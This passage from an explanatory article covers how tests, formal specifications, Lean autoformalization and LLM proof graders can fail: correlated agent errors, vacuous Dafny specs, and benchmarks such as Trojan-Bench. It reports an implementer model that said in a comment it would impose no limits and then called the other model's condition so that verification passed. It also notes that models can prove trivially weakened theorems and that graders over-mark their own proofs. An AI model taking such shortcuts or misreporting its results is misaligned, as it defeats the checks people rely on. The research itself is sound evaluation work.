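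The comparison between providers is even harder to interpret because it uses only one model from each. GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it was weaker at this kind of testing, not because a second provider adds little. It also used about 70,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the other verifier. Sion and April acknowledge that provider and capability are confounded. The study is a reason not to assume that a second provider will find more, but it doesn't show that using one is useless. A second provider should help most when the builder has made a mistake that a verifier using the same model would repeat, and here the builder had made no mistakes.

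### Why separate authors can fail together

Writing a test's expected value amounts to doing the program's work a second time for one input. Suppose a program is wrong on 2% of inputs and a separate tester would also get 2% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the tester is wrong on only 2% of the inputs where the program fails, so it catches nearly all of those failures. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the tester might be wrong on half of the inputs where the program fails. When both give the same wrong answer, the test passes and misses the bug. The tester's overall error rate is 2% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much protection the test gives.

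In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. Engineers of critical systems once hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

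Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone, because some parts are harder for everyone. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

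Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly reject a circle of radius 6. If whoever wrote a test made the same mistake, the test's expected value would match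 the program's wrong answer.

Changing the agent system often didn't help. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. But none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests failed in the main run, so a different system can sometimes avoid the others' mistakes. Majority voting among three programs also reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Voting corrects a mistake made by one program, but not one shared by two of the three. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson similarly limit their claim, describing their study as a test of only one hypothesis, statistical independence. A method can fail that test and still be worth using.

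Some joint failures started in the specification. One rule was ambiguous about which of two angles to compare, and the choice changed the answer in very close cases. Adding separate authors can't settle a question like that if they all work from the same document, although a separate reader may at least ask it. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the specification for their payments service. Verifiers that ran the same model as the builder but started with only the specification raised two of these points in at least three of five runs. One was whether an empty payment key is valid. Neither the builder nor the verifier that had the code from the start ever raised either point.

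## Formal verification of specifications that say too little

A test runs a program on a few inputs, while formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the program meets a written specification on every input. Software checks the proof, but it can't check whether the specification expresses what people intended, so a program can pass verification and still not do what they wanted.

Much of the research uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes a method and attaches preconditions, which the method may assume about its input, and postconditions, which must be true of its output. These conditions serve as the oracle, and the verifier tries to prove that every input that meets the preconditions leads to an output that meets the postconditions.

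### A sorting routine that returns nothing

In 2024, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, used a sorting routine to show how a specification can omit half of what its author meant. Slightly tidied, it looks like this:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i | 0 <= i < |output| - 1 :: output[i] <= output[i+1]
{
  return [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next. The body ignores its input and returns an empty list, yet the program verifies, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be out of order.

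The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. In Dafny, the programmer can add `ensures multiset(input) == multiset(output)`, where a multiset counts repeated items but ignores their order. The empty-list program then fails verification, because its output is a rearrangement of the input only when the input is empty. A programmer could also make the specification too strict by requiring the output to be identical to the input. The table applies all three specifications to the input 6, 2, 6.

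| Output | In order | In order and a rearrangement of the input | In order and identical to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1, 42, 100 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2, 6 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2, 6, 6 (correct) | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

The overly strict specification causes visible trouble because nobody can get a correct sorting routine to verify. With the weak specification, a correct routine verifies without trouble, but so would a later version that loses half the data.

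### Requests that never come

Hardware engineers met a similar problem in model checking, where software explores every state that a chip design can reach and checks whether a property always holds. For example, the property might be that every request is eventually granted. If the design never produces a request, the property still holds because no request goes ungranted, just as an empty list counts as sorted.

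*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) quotes a report by Beer and colleagues on hardware verification at IBM. They found that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in first verification runs, and that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The figure summarizes working experience, not a controlled count, and applies to first runs, before engineers could correct anything.

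Vacuity detection looks for such cases automatically. For the request property, the software can replace "granted" with something impossible and run the check again. The altered property can hold only if no request ever occurs, in which case the original check didn't test how the design handles requests. Ben-David and Kupferman write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that most vacuity algorithms mutate the specification, but that users find some of the results meaningless. For example, a property about an optional feature might hold vacuously just because the engineers deliberately switched the feature off.

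Software has the same problem. Goldweber and colleagues describe a smart contract, a program that handles funds on a blockchain, that had passed formal verification and been deployed with a double-spending vulnerability. Notional Finance found the bug in January 2022. The contract had passed verification despite the bug because part of its specification was vacuous.

### Two questions to put to a specification

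A useful check is whether every program would satisfy the specification. Suppose the sorting routine only had to put its output in order when the input had a negative length. No list has a negative length, so any program would verify. The original postcondition rules out some programs, such as one that returns 3, 1.

Another check is whether the specification rejects a deliberately wrong program. The original postcondition fails this check because it accepts the empty list as output. A specification can therefore rule something out and still be too weak to be useful. Like a mutation score, this check covers only the wrong programs that somebody tried.

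Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can settle whether a specification captures what its author wanted, because people express their intent informally and a specification is formal. Automated tools can find suspicious cases, but a person still has to decide what the program should do.

### IronSpec: changing the specification

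Goldweber and colleagues built three tools for finding such cases in Dafny.

The simplest is a sanity checker that reads the specification without running the verifier. It raises a high-severity flag if the postconditions don't depend on the input or don't constrain the output at all, a medium-severity flag if they constrain only part of the output, and a low-severity flag if they depend on only part of the input. The faulty sorting specification gets a high-severity flag because its postcondition never mentions the input.

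The next tool is a small proof about one concrete case, similar to a unit test. A tester who suspects that the sorting specification allows numbers to disappear can use the verifier to try to prove that the specification rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. The proof fails, but the claim could still be true, because the verifier may just need more help to prove it. The tester then tries to prove the opposite, that the specification accepts this output. That proof succeeds, which confirms the bug.

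The third tool mutates the specification and leaves the program alone, the reverse of ordinary mutation analysis. It needs a program that already verifies:

1. Make one small change to the specification, such as replacing "≤" with "<". IronSpec has nine kinds of change, covering arithmetic, comparisons, logic, sets and variable names, among other things.
2. Discard the result if it is equivalent to the original specification or weaker, since the program is bound to satisfy it.
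3. Discard it if the change makes the specification vacuous.
4. Run the full proof again. If it still passes, the program satisfies a stricter specification than the one its authors wrote.

A surviving mutant shows that the original specification permits behaviour the program doesn't have, and a person then decides whether this was intended. This won't necessarily reveal a missing requirement. In the sorting example, changing "≤" to "<" produces a specification that a correct routine fails whenever the input contains duplicates, so the tool discards that mutant and the tester gets no hint from it that half the specification is missing. The sanity checker is cruder but finds the problem immediately.

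The researchers tried the tools on 14 specifications: six of their own with planted bugs, two with artificial bugs from an earlier study, and six from real open-source systems. They found ten bugs in the real systems, at least one in each, and the developers confirmed them all. The sanity checker gave the first hint of five of these bugs. Only one of the five had a high-severity flag, but each of the other four took less than an hour to track down.

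Two of those five were in a verified encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The postconditions for encrypting and decrypting covered only some parts of a complicated output. An encryption method that returned a single zero byte for every message would still have passed verification. The library's actual code appeared to be correct, so the main danger was that a later change could break it without making the proof fail.

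### MutDafny: changing the program

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that plants a fault in a verified program, leaves the specification unchanged and runs the verifier again. If the faulty program still verifies, the specification may be too weak.

The tool has 40 mutation operators, or kinds of fault. The researchers collected 147 operators from tools for other programming languages and reduced them to 30 distinct ones that work in Dafny. They derived ten new operators from 1,475 Dafny project changes whose descriptions suggested bug fixes. The new operators include swapping two arguments in a call, exchanging neighbouring statements and reading the wrong field of an object, such as multiplying an item's price by itself instead of by the stock. Specifications caught a smaller share of the faults made with the new operators than of those made with the other 30.

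MutDafny produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. The specifications killed 64.6% of them, 25.7% survived, and the rest were invalid or timed out. The average mutation score per program was 82%, but more than half of the methods and functions had no postcondition, so many mutants were in code that no specification directly described.

Amaral and colleagues then inspected all 284 survivors that affected methods with postconditions in 24 randomly chosen files:

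| What the surviving mutant turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A sign of a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 | 55% |
| Unclear | 50 | 18% |

The 77 useful survivors revealed five weak specifications. Three were for methods that compare two lists and return the elements found in both, or in the first but not the second. Each specification required every returned element to belong in the result but allowed elements to be missing, so an empty list was always acceptable. Another method inserts a value into a search tree, a structure that keeps values in order. Its specification required the output to be a properly ordered tree but not to contain the new value. The last method adds up the common divisors of two numbers, and its specification would accept a sum that left some out.

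Language models wrote four of these programs for an earlier study. Other researchers had already reported three of the weaknesses, which is some confirmation that the method finds real problems. The study didn't compare specifications written by models and people, so it can't show whether models write weaker ones.

The inspection took eight hours, or about an hour and a half for each weak specification. At the same rate, checking all 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take more than 300 hours. Goldweber and colleagues mutate specifications instead of programs, partly to limit this kind of manual work. Software can often determine that one specification is weaker than another and discard it, but it has no comparable way to dismiss a harmless change to a program. Amaral and colleagues suggest running MutDafny on each new component as it is written, which would at least spread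 out the work.

Random testing can also expose weak specifications. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* describes an approach that flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely used benchmarks as requiring too little. Researchers use these benchmarks to judge whether AI systems can write verified programs, so a system could earn credit for a program that meets a weak specification but does the wrong thing.

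### Two agents that formalise the same rules

Another way to check a specification is to have a second agent work from the same text and see whether the results agree. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this on numerical eligibility rules for clinical trials, such as limits on age or body mass index. One model, the Specifier, turned the rules into a Dafny condition. Another, the Implementer, wrote a method to decide whether a patient was eligible. The verifier then had to prove that the method and the condition gave the same answer for every possible patient.

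In a first version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. Verification succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the mutation check caught every planted fault. Neither result was strong evidence for the method, because the list gave both models the answers and left them nothing to disagree about.

In the redesigned version, each model read the original text. The Implementer received the names and types of the variables in the Specifier's condition, but not its limits. If the Specifier wrote "age ≥ 18" and the Implementer wrote "age > 18", verification would fail because the two conditions disagree about patients aged exactly 18. The two readings of one trial differed in this way. For another, one reading required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18.

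Maji ran two further checks whenever a method passed verification. The mutation check altered the condition, for example by making it always true or always false, shifting a limit or reversing a comparison, and required the verifier to reject every altered version. The structural audit searched the Implementer's code for a direct call to the Specifier's condition, which would guarantee agreement because the method would return the other model's answer.

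The table gives the results for 96 trial documents, leaving out those where a model failed to produce comparable output. A coverage gap means that one model missed conditions the other found, but the rest of their conditions did not contradict each other.

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Agreement after the audit | Contradiction | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
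| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 13.2% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

The audit removed one of 13 agreements in the third row. In that case, the Implementer had written in a comment that it would impose no numerical limits because the text contained none, but then called the Specifier's condition anyway. When Maji repeated the experiment three times, the average correction for this pair was 1.5 percentage points, so this shortcut probably occurred about four times in total. The audit finds only calls that use the condition's name, so it would miss a less direct shortcut.

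The corrected figures still include one agreement that failed the mutation check. The agreed condition, in the second row, was so restrictive that no patient could satisfy it. Subtracting it as well would lower the rate from 53.0% to 51.8%. Both corrections are small, and most of the useful information comes from the disagreements.

It's harder to tell why the models disagreed. The Specifier was always told to read the text literally and the Implementer to infer its intended meaning, so swapping the models also swapped their instructions. The drop from 53.0% to 14.3% could come from the models or the instructions. Longer sets of rules were harder. When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, agreement fell from 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight or more. The Implementer had only one attempt, so it couldn't use counterexamples to fix its code.

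None of these percentages measures accuracy, because Maji had no correct answers to compare with. Two models that misread a rule in the same way would count as agreeing. With the newest pair of models, the overall agreement rate hardly changed across three runs, but only 51% of documents got the same outcome in all three. A disagreement is a good reason for a person to read the original rule, but agreement in a single run is fairly weak evidence that both models understood it.

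### Theorems that compile but mean something else

Mathematicians face the same problem in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that software can check. Someone who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part, and the file will still compile with a warning. AI systems therefore often treat a theorem as proved if the file has no errors and no `sorry`. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. It is sensible if a person wrote the theorem's statement and the model supplied only the proof, but it isn't enough if the model also translated the statement from English, a task known as autoformalization.

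*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The interval from 0 to 1, including both ends, is a compact set. The next table adapts three possible translations of the theorem, where *K* is the compact set and *f* is the function.

| Translation | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| If *K* is not empty, some point *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | Yes, and it is the intended theorem |
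| The same, without "if *K* is not empty" | No, because an empty set contains no point *x* |
| For every *y* in *K*, some *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Yes, but trivially, because *x* can be *y* itself |

All three can compile as statements. The middle one does limited harm, because it is false and so nobody can prove it. The bottom one only swaps "some *x*" and "every *y*", but it holds for any function, continuous or not. A model could prove it in one line, with no errors and no `sorry`, and appear to have proved the textbook theorem. If the result entered a shared library under the theorem's name, other people might cite it for something it doesn't establish.

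A hidden assumption can similarly make a theorem too easy to prove. *Discover and Prove* (2026) identifies three recurring faults in the formal statements used to test theorem-proving systems. Some contain the answer a human contestant would have to find, some include only part of the original conclusion, and others add premises the contestant doesn't have. For example, a problem might be to find the smallest number with some property, while its formal version gives the number and requires only a proof that it has the property.

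Simple rules about what a file must contain don't solve this. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes five ways in which a generated Lean file compiled without stating the theorem, some of which appeared after the researchers had tightened their checks:

- The file was empty.
- It defined a technical term, "congruent number", as simply `True`.
- It defined the term correctly but left out the theorem.
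- It hid a `sorry` inside a supporting definition.
- It stated one half of the theorem correctly and omitted the other half.

Software could catch the first and the fourth with a better search. The fifth needs somebody to compare the file with the original theorem.

### How often the translation is wrong

In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of the statements produced by a leading translation system differed in meaning from the original. The earlier Lean Workbook, a collection of about 57,000 problems translated by language models, had a reported accuracy of 93.5% after filtering, but Breen and colleagues note that later analyses found errors of meaning in a significant share of the examples. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different mathematics and rely on different methods of deciding what counts as an error. Both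 imply error rates high enough that a statement that compiles still needs checking.

Several systems now give that job to a language model. *AIProver* (2026) has the model go through the English theorem clause by clause and identify which part of the Lean statement expresses each object, assumption, quantifier and conclusion. The model then checks the Lean statement for anything that the English doesn't contain. This should catch the swapped quantifiers and an added premise that makes the theorem easier. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores several aspects of a translation separately, and a high average can't compensate for a serious error such as proving the converse.

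The checking model can still make mistakes, so benchmark builders tend not to rely on it alone. For *MathAdv* (2026), a second model and a human expert checked the meaning of each statement, and another expert reviewed the ones they approved. *Discover and Prove* reports that its researchers re-examined every statement by hand because they thought the available automatic methods couldn't guarantee a match.

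A word-for-word translation can be wrong too. The textbook sentence about continuous functions leaves out the condition that the set is nonempty because mathematicians take it for granted. A strictly literal comparison would therefore accept the false translation and reject the correct one, which states the condition. Some source statements are themselves false. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost necessary context during extraction. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so a system that keeps revising its translation until it finds a proof will prove a different theorem.

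## Finding hidden errors in written mathematical proofs

Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, but only after someone has translated the whole proof into its language. Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and general-purpose models have also been better at proving things that way. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about four times as many university competition problems in ordinary language as the best Lean-writing system solved in Lean. Ordinary-language proofs can't be run like code, so a person or a model has to judge whether each step follows.

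### A false proof in familiar words

Many textbooks prove that √2 is irrational, meaning that it isn't a fraction of two whole numbers. Here is the same argument with 4 in place of 2:

1. Suppose √4 = *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then *a*² = 4*b*², so 4 divides *a*².
3. Therefore 4 divides *a*, and *a* = 4*c* for some whole number *c*.
4. Substituting gives 16*c*² = 4*b*², so *b*² = 4*c*² and 4 divides *b*².
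5. Therefore 4 divides *b* as well. This contradicts step 1, so √4 is irrational.

But √4 is 2. Step 3 is wrong because 4 can divide *a*² without dividing *a*, as it does when *a* is 2, and step 5 repeats the mistake. The textbook version works because a prime number that divides *a*² must also divide *a*, but 4 isn't prime. The algebra is correct throughout, and a reader would expect every sentence in such a proof.

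| Number under the root | "If it divides *a*², it divides *a*" | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | True | True | Sound |
| 12 | False, for example when *a* is 6 | True | Flawed |
| 4 | False, for example when *a* is 2 | False | Flawed |

The version for √12 is the hardest to catch, because its conclusion is true and a reader who checks only the conclusion will find nothing wrong. (A sound proof would use the prime number 3 instead of 12.)

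Longer proofs are more likely to contain an error. If each of 50 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 60% chance of being right, so a reader can find almost every step convincing and still be wrong to accept the result.

### How to build a proof grader

A typical proof grader is a language model that receives the problem, the proof and two aids. One is a reference solution, a proof known to be correct. The other is a marking scheme, which divides the available points among the parts of the argument. Mathematical Olympiads usually mark each problem from 0 to 7. A scheme for √12 might look like this:

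| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Assume a fraction in lowest terms and derive *a*² = 12*b*² | 2 |
| Justify that some number greater than 1 divides *a* | 3 |
| Show that the same number divides *b*, and reach the contradiction | 2 |

The flawed proof earns the 2 points in the top row and none in the middle row. Its algebra in the bottom row is correct but depends on the false step, so a grader that marks each row separately might give 4 points, while one that accounts for that dependence would give 2.

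The grader also has to check each step for errors that the scheme doesn't mention. Three kinds are common:

- A quantifier error claims too much about "every" or "some". In the √12 proof, step 3 needs a rule that holds for every *a*, but the rule works for 12 and 24 and fails for 6.
- A circular argument assumes what it sets out to prove. An example would be to write √12 as 2√3, then say that √3 is irrational because it is half of √12.
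- An unstated assumption is one that the argument needs but never mentions. The textbook proof for √2 often doesn't say that 2 is prime, so it is easy to copy the proof for a number that isn't.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each aid helps. Experts marked 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 145 competition problems. Six models then tried to reproduce the marks. The table gives the results for o3, the best of the six. A positive number in the last column means the grader was too generous.

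| What o3 received besides the problem and proof | Average error in points | Within one point of the experts | Average over-marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7% | +0.01 |

The bottom row shows the finished system, ProofGrader. The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, and repeating the grading helped only slightly. Asking o3 to criticise and revise its own mark made little difference. When o3 had to classify the proof as right or wrong and list the errors before marking it, its average marking error rose from 0.96 to 1.07.

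Without either aid, o3 overscored bad proofs the most, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without a solution to compare against has trouble judging how much progress a proof has made.

ProofGrader's marks are fairly close to those of the experts, who were within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one of them marked. But the experts and ProofGrader used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme, it agreed with the experts less. Part of the agreement therefore comes from sharing a scheme, and a grader facing a new theorem wouldn't share a scheme with experts.

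An imperfect grader can still be useful for choosing among proofs. On 29 problems with 16 attempts each, the proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7. A grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs averaging 2.48, and choosing the best attempt every time would have averaged 4.62.

### Credit for sophistication

ProofGrader gave too much credit to 10.8% of proofs and too little to 12.2%. These seem to be shares of all 435 proofs, since they add up to 23%, about the share on which its grade differed from the experts' by more than a point. To find out why it misgraded proofs, Ma and colleagues inspected 50 on which at least two of the five runs had been off by two points or more.

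Many of the proofs that ProofGrader over-marked had false central claims but followed the structure of the marking scheme or used an elaborate framework, such as a specially designed transformation. ProofGrader also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in the explanation. When it under-marked proofs, it penalised an early misstep in an otherwise correct argument, deducted points twice for the same flaw, or demanded a justification for very small steps. Because the rates of over-marking and under-marking were nearly equal, the errors cancelled out across hundreds of proofs and the average bias was almost zero, but a student or researcher with a single proof could still get the wrong mark.

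Graders were also less accurate on proofs by their own model. In this table, from single runs with both aids, each cell gives the average error, followed by the average over-marking in brackets:

| Grader | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 (−0.37) | 0.78 (+0.31) | 0.99 (−0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 (−0.09) | 1.62 (+1.42) | 1.18 (+0.45) |
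| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 (+0.23) | 1.43 (+0.96) | 1.50 (+0.99) |

Gemini and R1 scored their own proofs too high, which fits the common worry about self-grading. But o3, the model behind ProofGrader, scored its own proofs too low. All three graders also scored Gemini's proofs too high, so something in how Gemini writes may make its errors hard for any grader to see.

### Trojan-Bench: damaging a correct proof

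Those 435 proofs contain whatever mistakes the models happened to make. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, choose the mistakes themselves. Their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, starts from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO):

1. Match each part of the correct solution to a row of the marking scheme.
2. Pick a target grade at random.
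3. Insert errors into the parts that must lose points, with heavier penalties for parts on which the rest of the proof depends.
4. Have two experts grade every result separately, then settle their disagreements.

This produced 48 solutions with 71 planted errors:

| Kind of error | What it means | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | A claim lacks the argument it needs | 27 |
| Misapplied theorem | The theorem is the wrong one, or its conditions don't hold | 18 |
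| Conceptual error | The proof uses a wrong construction or misreads the problem | 12 |
| Computational slip | A small mistake leaves the main argument intact | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | The argument is correct as far as it goes but doesn't explain every step or condition | 6 |

An omission can be harder to notice than a misapplied theorem, such as the divisibility rule used with 12. USAMO's first problem asks for a proof that the digits of *n*^*k* in base 2*n* are all large when *n* is a large enough odd number. The correct solution states that there are at most *k* digits, then shows that each is large. One damaged version omits the statement about the number of digits and loses one point, although every remaining sentence is true.

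Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, 14 of them both with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Their main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

Kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The measure weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the marks, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts' agreement was 0.76, and some standards for automated marking in education require at least 0.70.

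The next table shows eight of the models. Each mark is the most frequent one in 16 attempts, and "aids" means the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Grader | Kappa with aids | Kappa without | Over-marking with aids | Over-marking without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with extended reasoning) | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (with extended reasoning) | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.54 | −1.35 |
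| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.04 | +1.27 |

No model reached 0.70 under any grading method. The test has only 48 proofs of six theorems, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The test also leaves out the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which might do better.

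The aids helped the stronger graders but made GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B worse at grading. One problem asks for a fair way to share a ring of cupcakes. The correct proof matches people with segments of the ring, but a damaged version matches them with individual cupcakes, which invalidates the rest of the proof. The experts gave the damaged version 0 out of 7. Without the aids, Kimi K2.5 listed six major problems and gave it an average of 0.69. With the aids, Kimi K2.5 gave it 7 in all 16 attempts and labeled the broken construction a workable reformulation.

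Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to the grader matching words against the marking scheme. The damaged proof names the right theorem and follows the right outline, so it contains something resembling each row of the scheme. This is similar to ProofGrader's tendency to credit elaborate frameworks, and suggests that a marking scheme can itself lead a grader to reward superficial rigour.

Gemini 3 Pro identified the cupcake error but still gave the proof an average score of 5.25. It deducted points for the faulty construction, then gave full marks for two later parts that depended on it. The grader that gives the √12 proof 4 points instead of 2 makes the same kind of mistake.

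### Which errors the graders miss

Trojan-Bench records the type of each planted error, but its seven measures all compare marks. They don't show whether a grader found the planted error, because a grader could deduct the right number of marks for the wrong reason. They also don't show whether graders detect misapplied theorems more often than logical gaps. To test detection, researchers would need to ask the grader to identify the faulty step and compare its answer with the planted error.

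A little evidence suggests that Gemini 3 Pro has most trouble marking proofs that deserve almost no points. It over-marked the worst proofs by about 2.6 points on average, but marked the perfect ones correctly. Some of this pattern is built into the scale, since any error in marking a proof worth 0 must be too generous, and any error in marking a proof worth 7 must be too harsh.

Majority voting didn't help Gemini much, because all 16 attempts gave the same mark on 38 of the 48 proofs. Ospanov and colleagues instead built MABGrader, which makes the model argue for marks it wouldn't have chosen:

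1. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes the best justification it can.
2. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates how fair each justification is.
3. For the remaining rounds, the system picks the mark with the highest priority and has the judge rate it again.
4. After 16 ratings, it chooses a mark from the accumulated results.

Priority = average rating so far + 0.25 × √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

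Here *t* is the round number and *n* is the number of times the judge has rated that mark. Because of the second term, marks the judge has rarely rated also get some attention.

With this method, Gemini's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 and its average over-marking fell from 1.38 points to 0.34. The case for a low mark was often strong, because making it didn't require explaining away a basic error. But MABGrader also chooses the lower mark when two tie, and in one of the paper's examples this rule alone produced the right answer. A preference for low marks helps on Trojan-Bench, which consists almost entirely of damaged proofs. It could cause false alarms on sound proofs, but the benchmark has too few of them to test this.

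### Planted errors and natural ones

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former competitors at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, labelled 43% of the proofs correct and the rest incorrect. The models made the errors naturally while writing the proofs, so nobody knows in advance where the errors are or how many a proof contains.

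Many of the flawed proofs in the corpus resemble the one for √12. On problems with a numerical answer, o3's success rate fell by almost 30% when the judges required a correct proof as well as the right answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 8%.

The labels are good but not perfect. Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904 and *p* is about 5%. Most disagreements came from an error that one judge overlooked. The true error rate could be higher than 5%, because two judges can overlook the same error, just as separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

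On these natural proofs, GPT-5's verdicts were right 90.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges'. This figure isn't directly comparable with its kappa of 0.62 on Trojan-Bench, because deciding whether a proof is correct is easier than giving it the right mark from 0 to 7.

The comparison is fairer for two Qwen models, which Ospanov and colleagues tested on both Trojan-Bench and the 435 proofs that Ma and colleagues had collected. Both tests use marks from 0 to 7, and the models had the reference solution and marking scheme each time.

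| Model | Kappa on planted errors | Kappa on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on planted errors | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training on planted errors | 0.47 | 0.81 |

The planted errors were much harder to grade. A likely reason is that a damaged solution keeps the structure and most of the wording of the correct one, while a model that can't solve a problem often makes more obvious mistakes. The two tests also use different problems and have different spreads of marks, which affects kappa, so the size of the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much harder the planted errors are.

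The training data came from an automatic version of the planting procedure. Claude Opus 4.6 received a correct solution and the number of points each part should earn, and wrote errors that a competent student might make. It then criticised and revised the result until it accepted the same version twice in a row or reached five rounds. In an audit of 50 of these proofs, about 83% of the intended marks were within one point of the experts' marks.

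Training on planted errors improved the smaller model's grading of natural proofs from 0.70 to 0.79, so planted and natural errors must have something in common. The larger model barely improved, and without the aids its score on natural proofs went from 0.49 to 0.48. Planted errors are useful for finding a grader's weaknesses and for training it, but its score on them doesn't measure how often it will miss a mistake in natural proofs.

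### Research problems and seven ways to fail

Research problems come with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe a system that writes and checks proofs for problems that, as far as the experts who proposed them knew, nobody had solved. Before and during its development, the researchers tried coding agents on research problems and saw seven kinds of failure. They designed a response to each:

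| Failure | What happens | QED's response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared context | The model that wrote the proof checks it and accepts its own reasoning | Separate prover and verifier |
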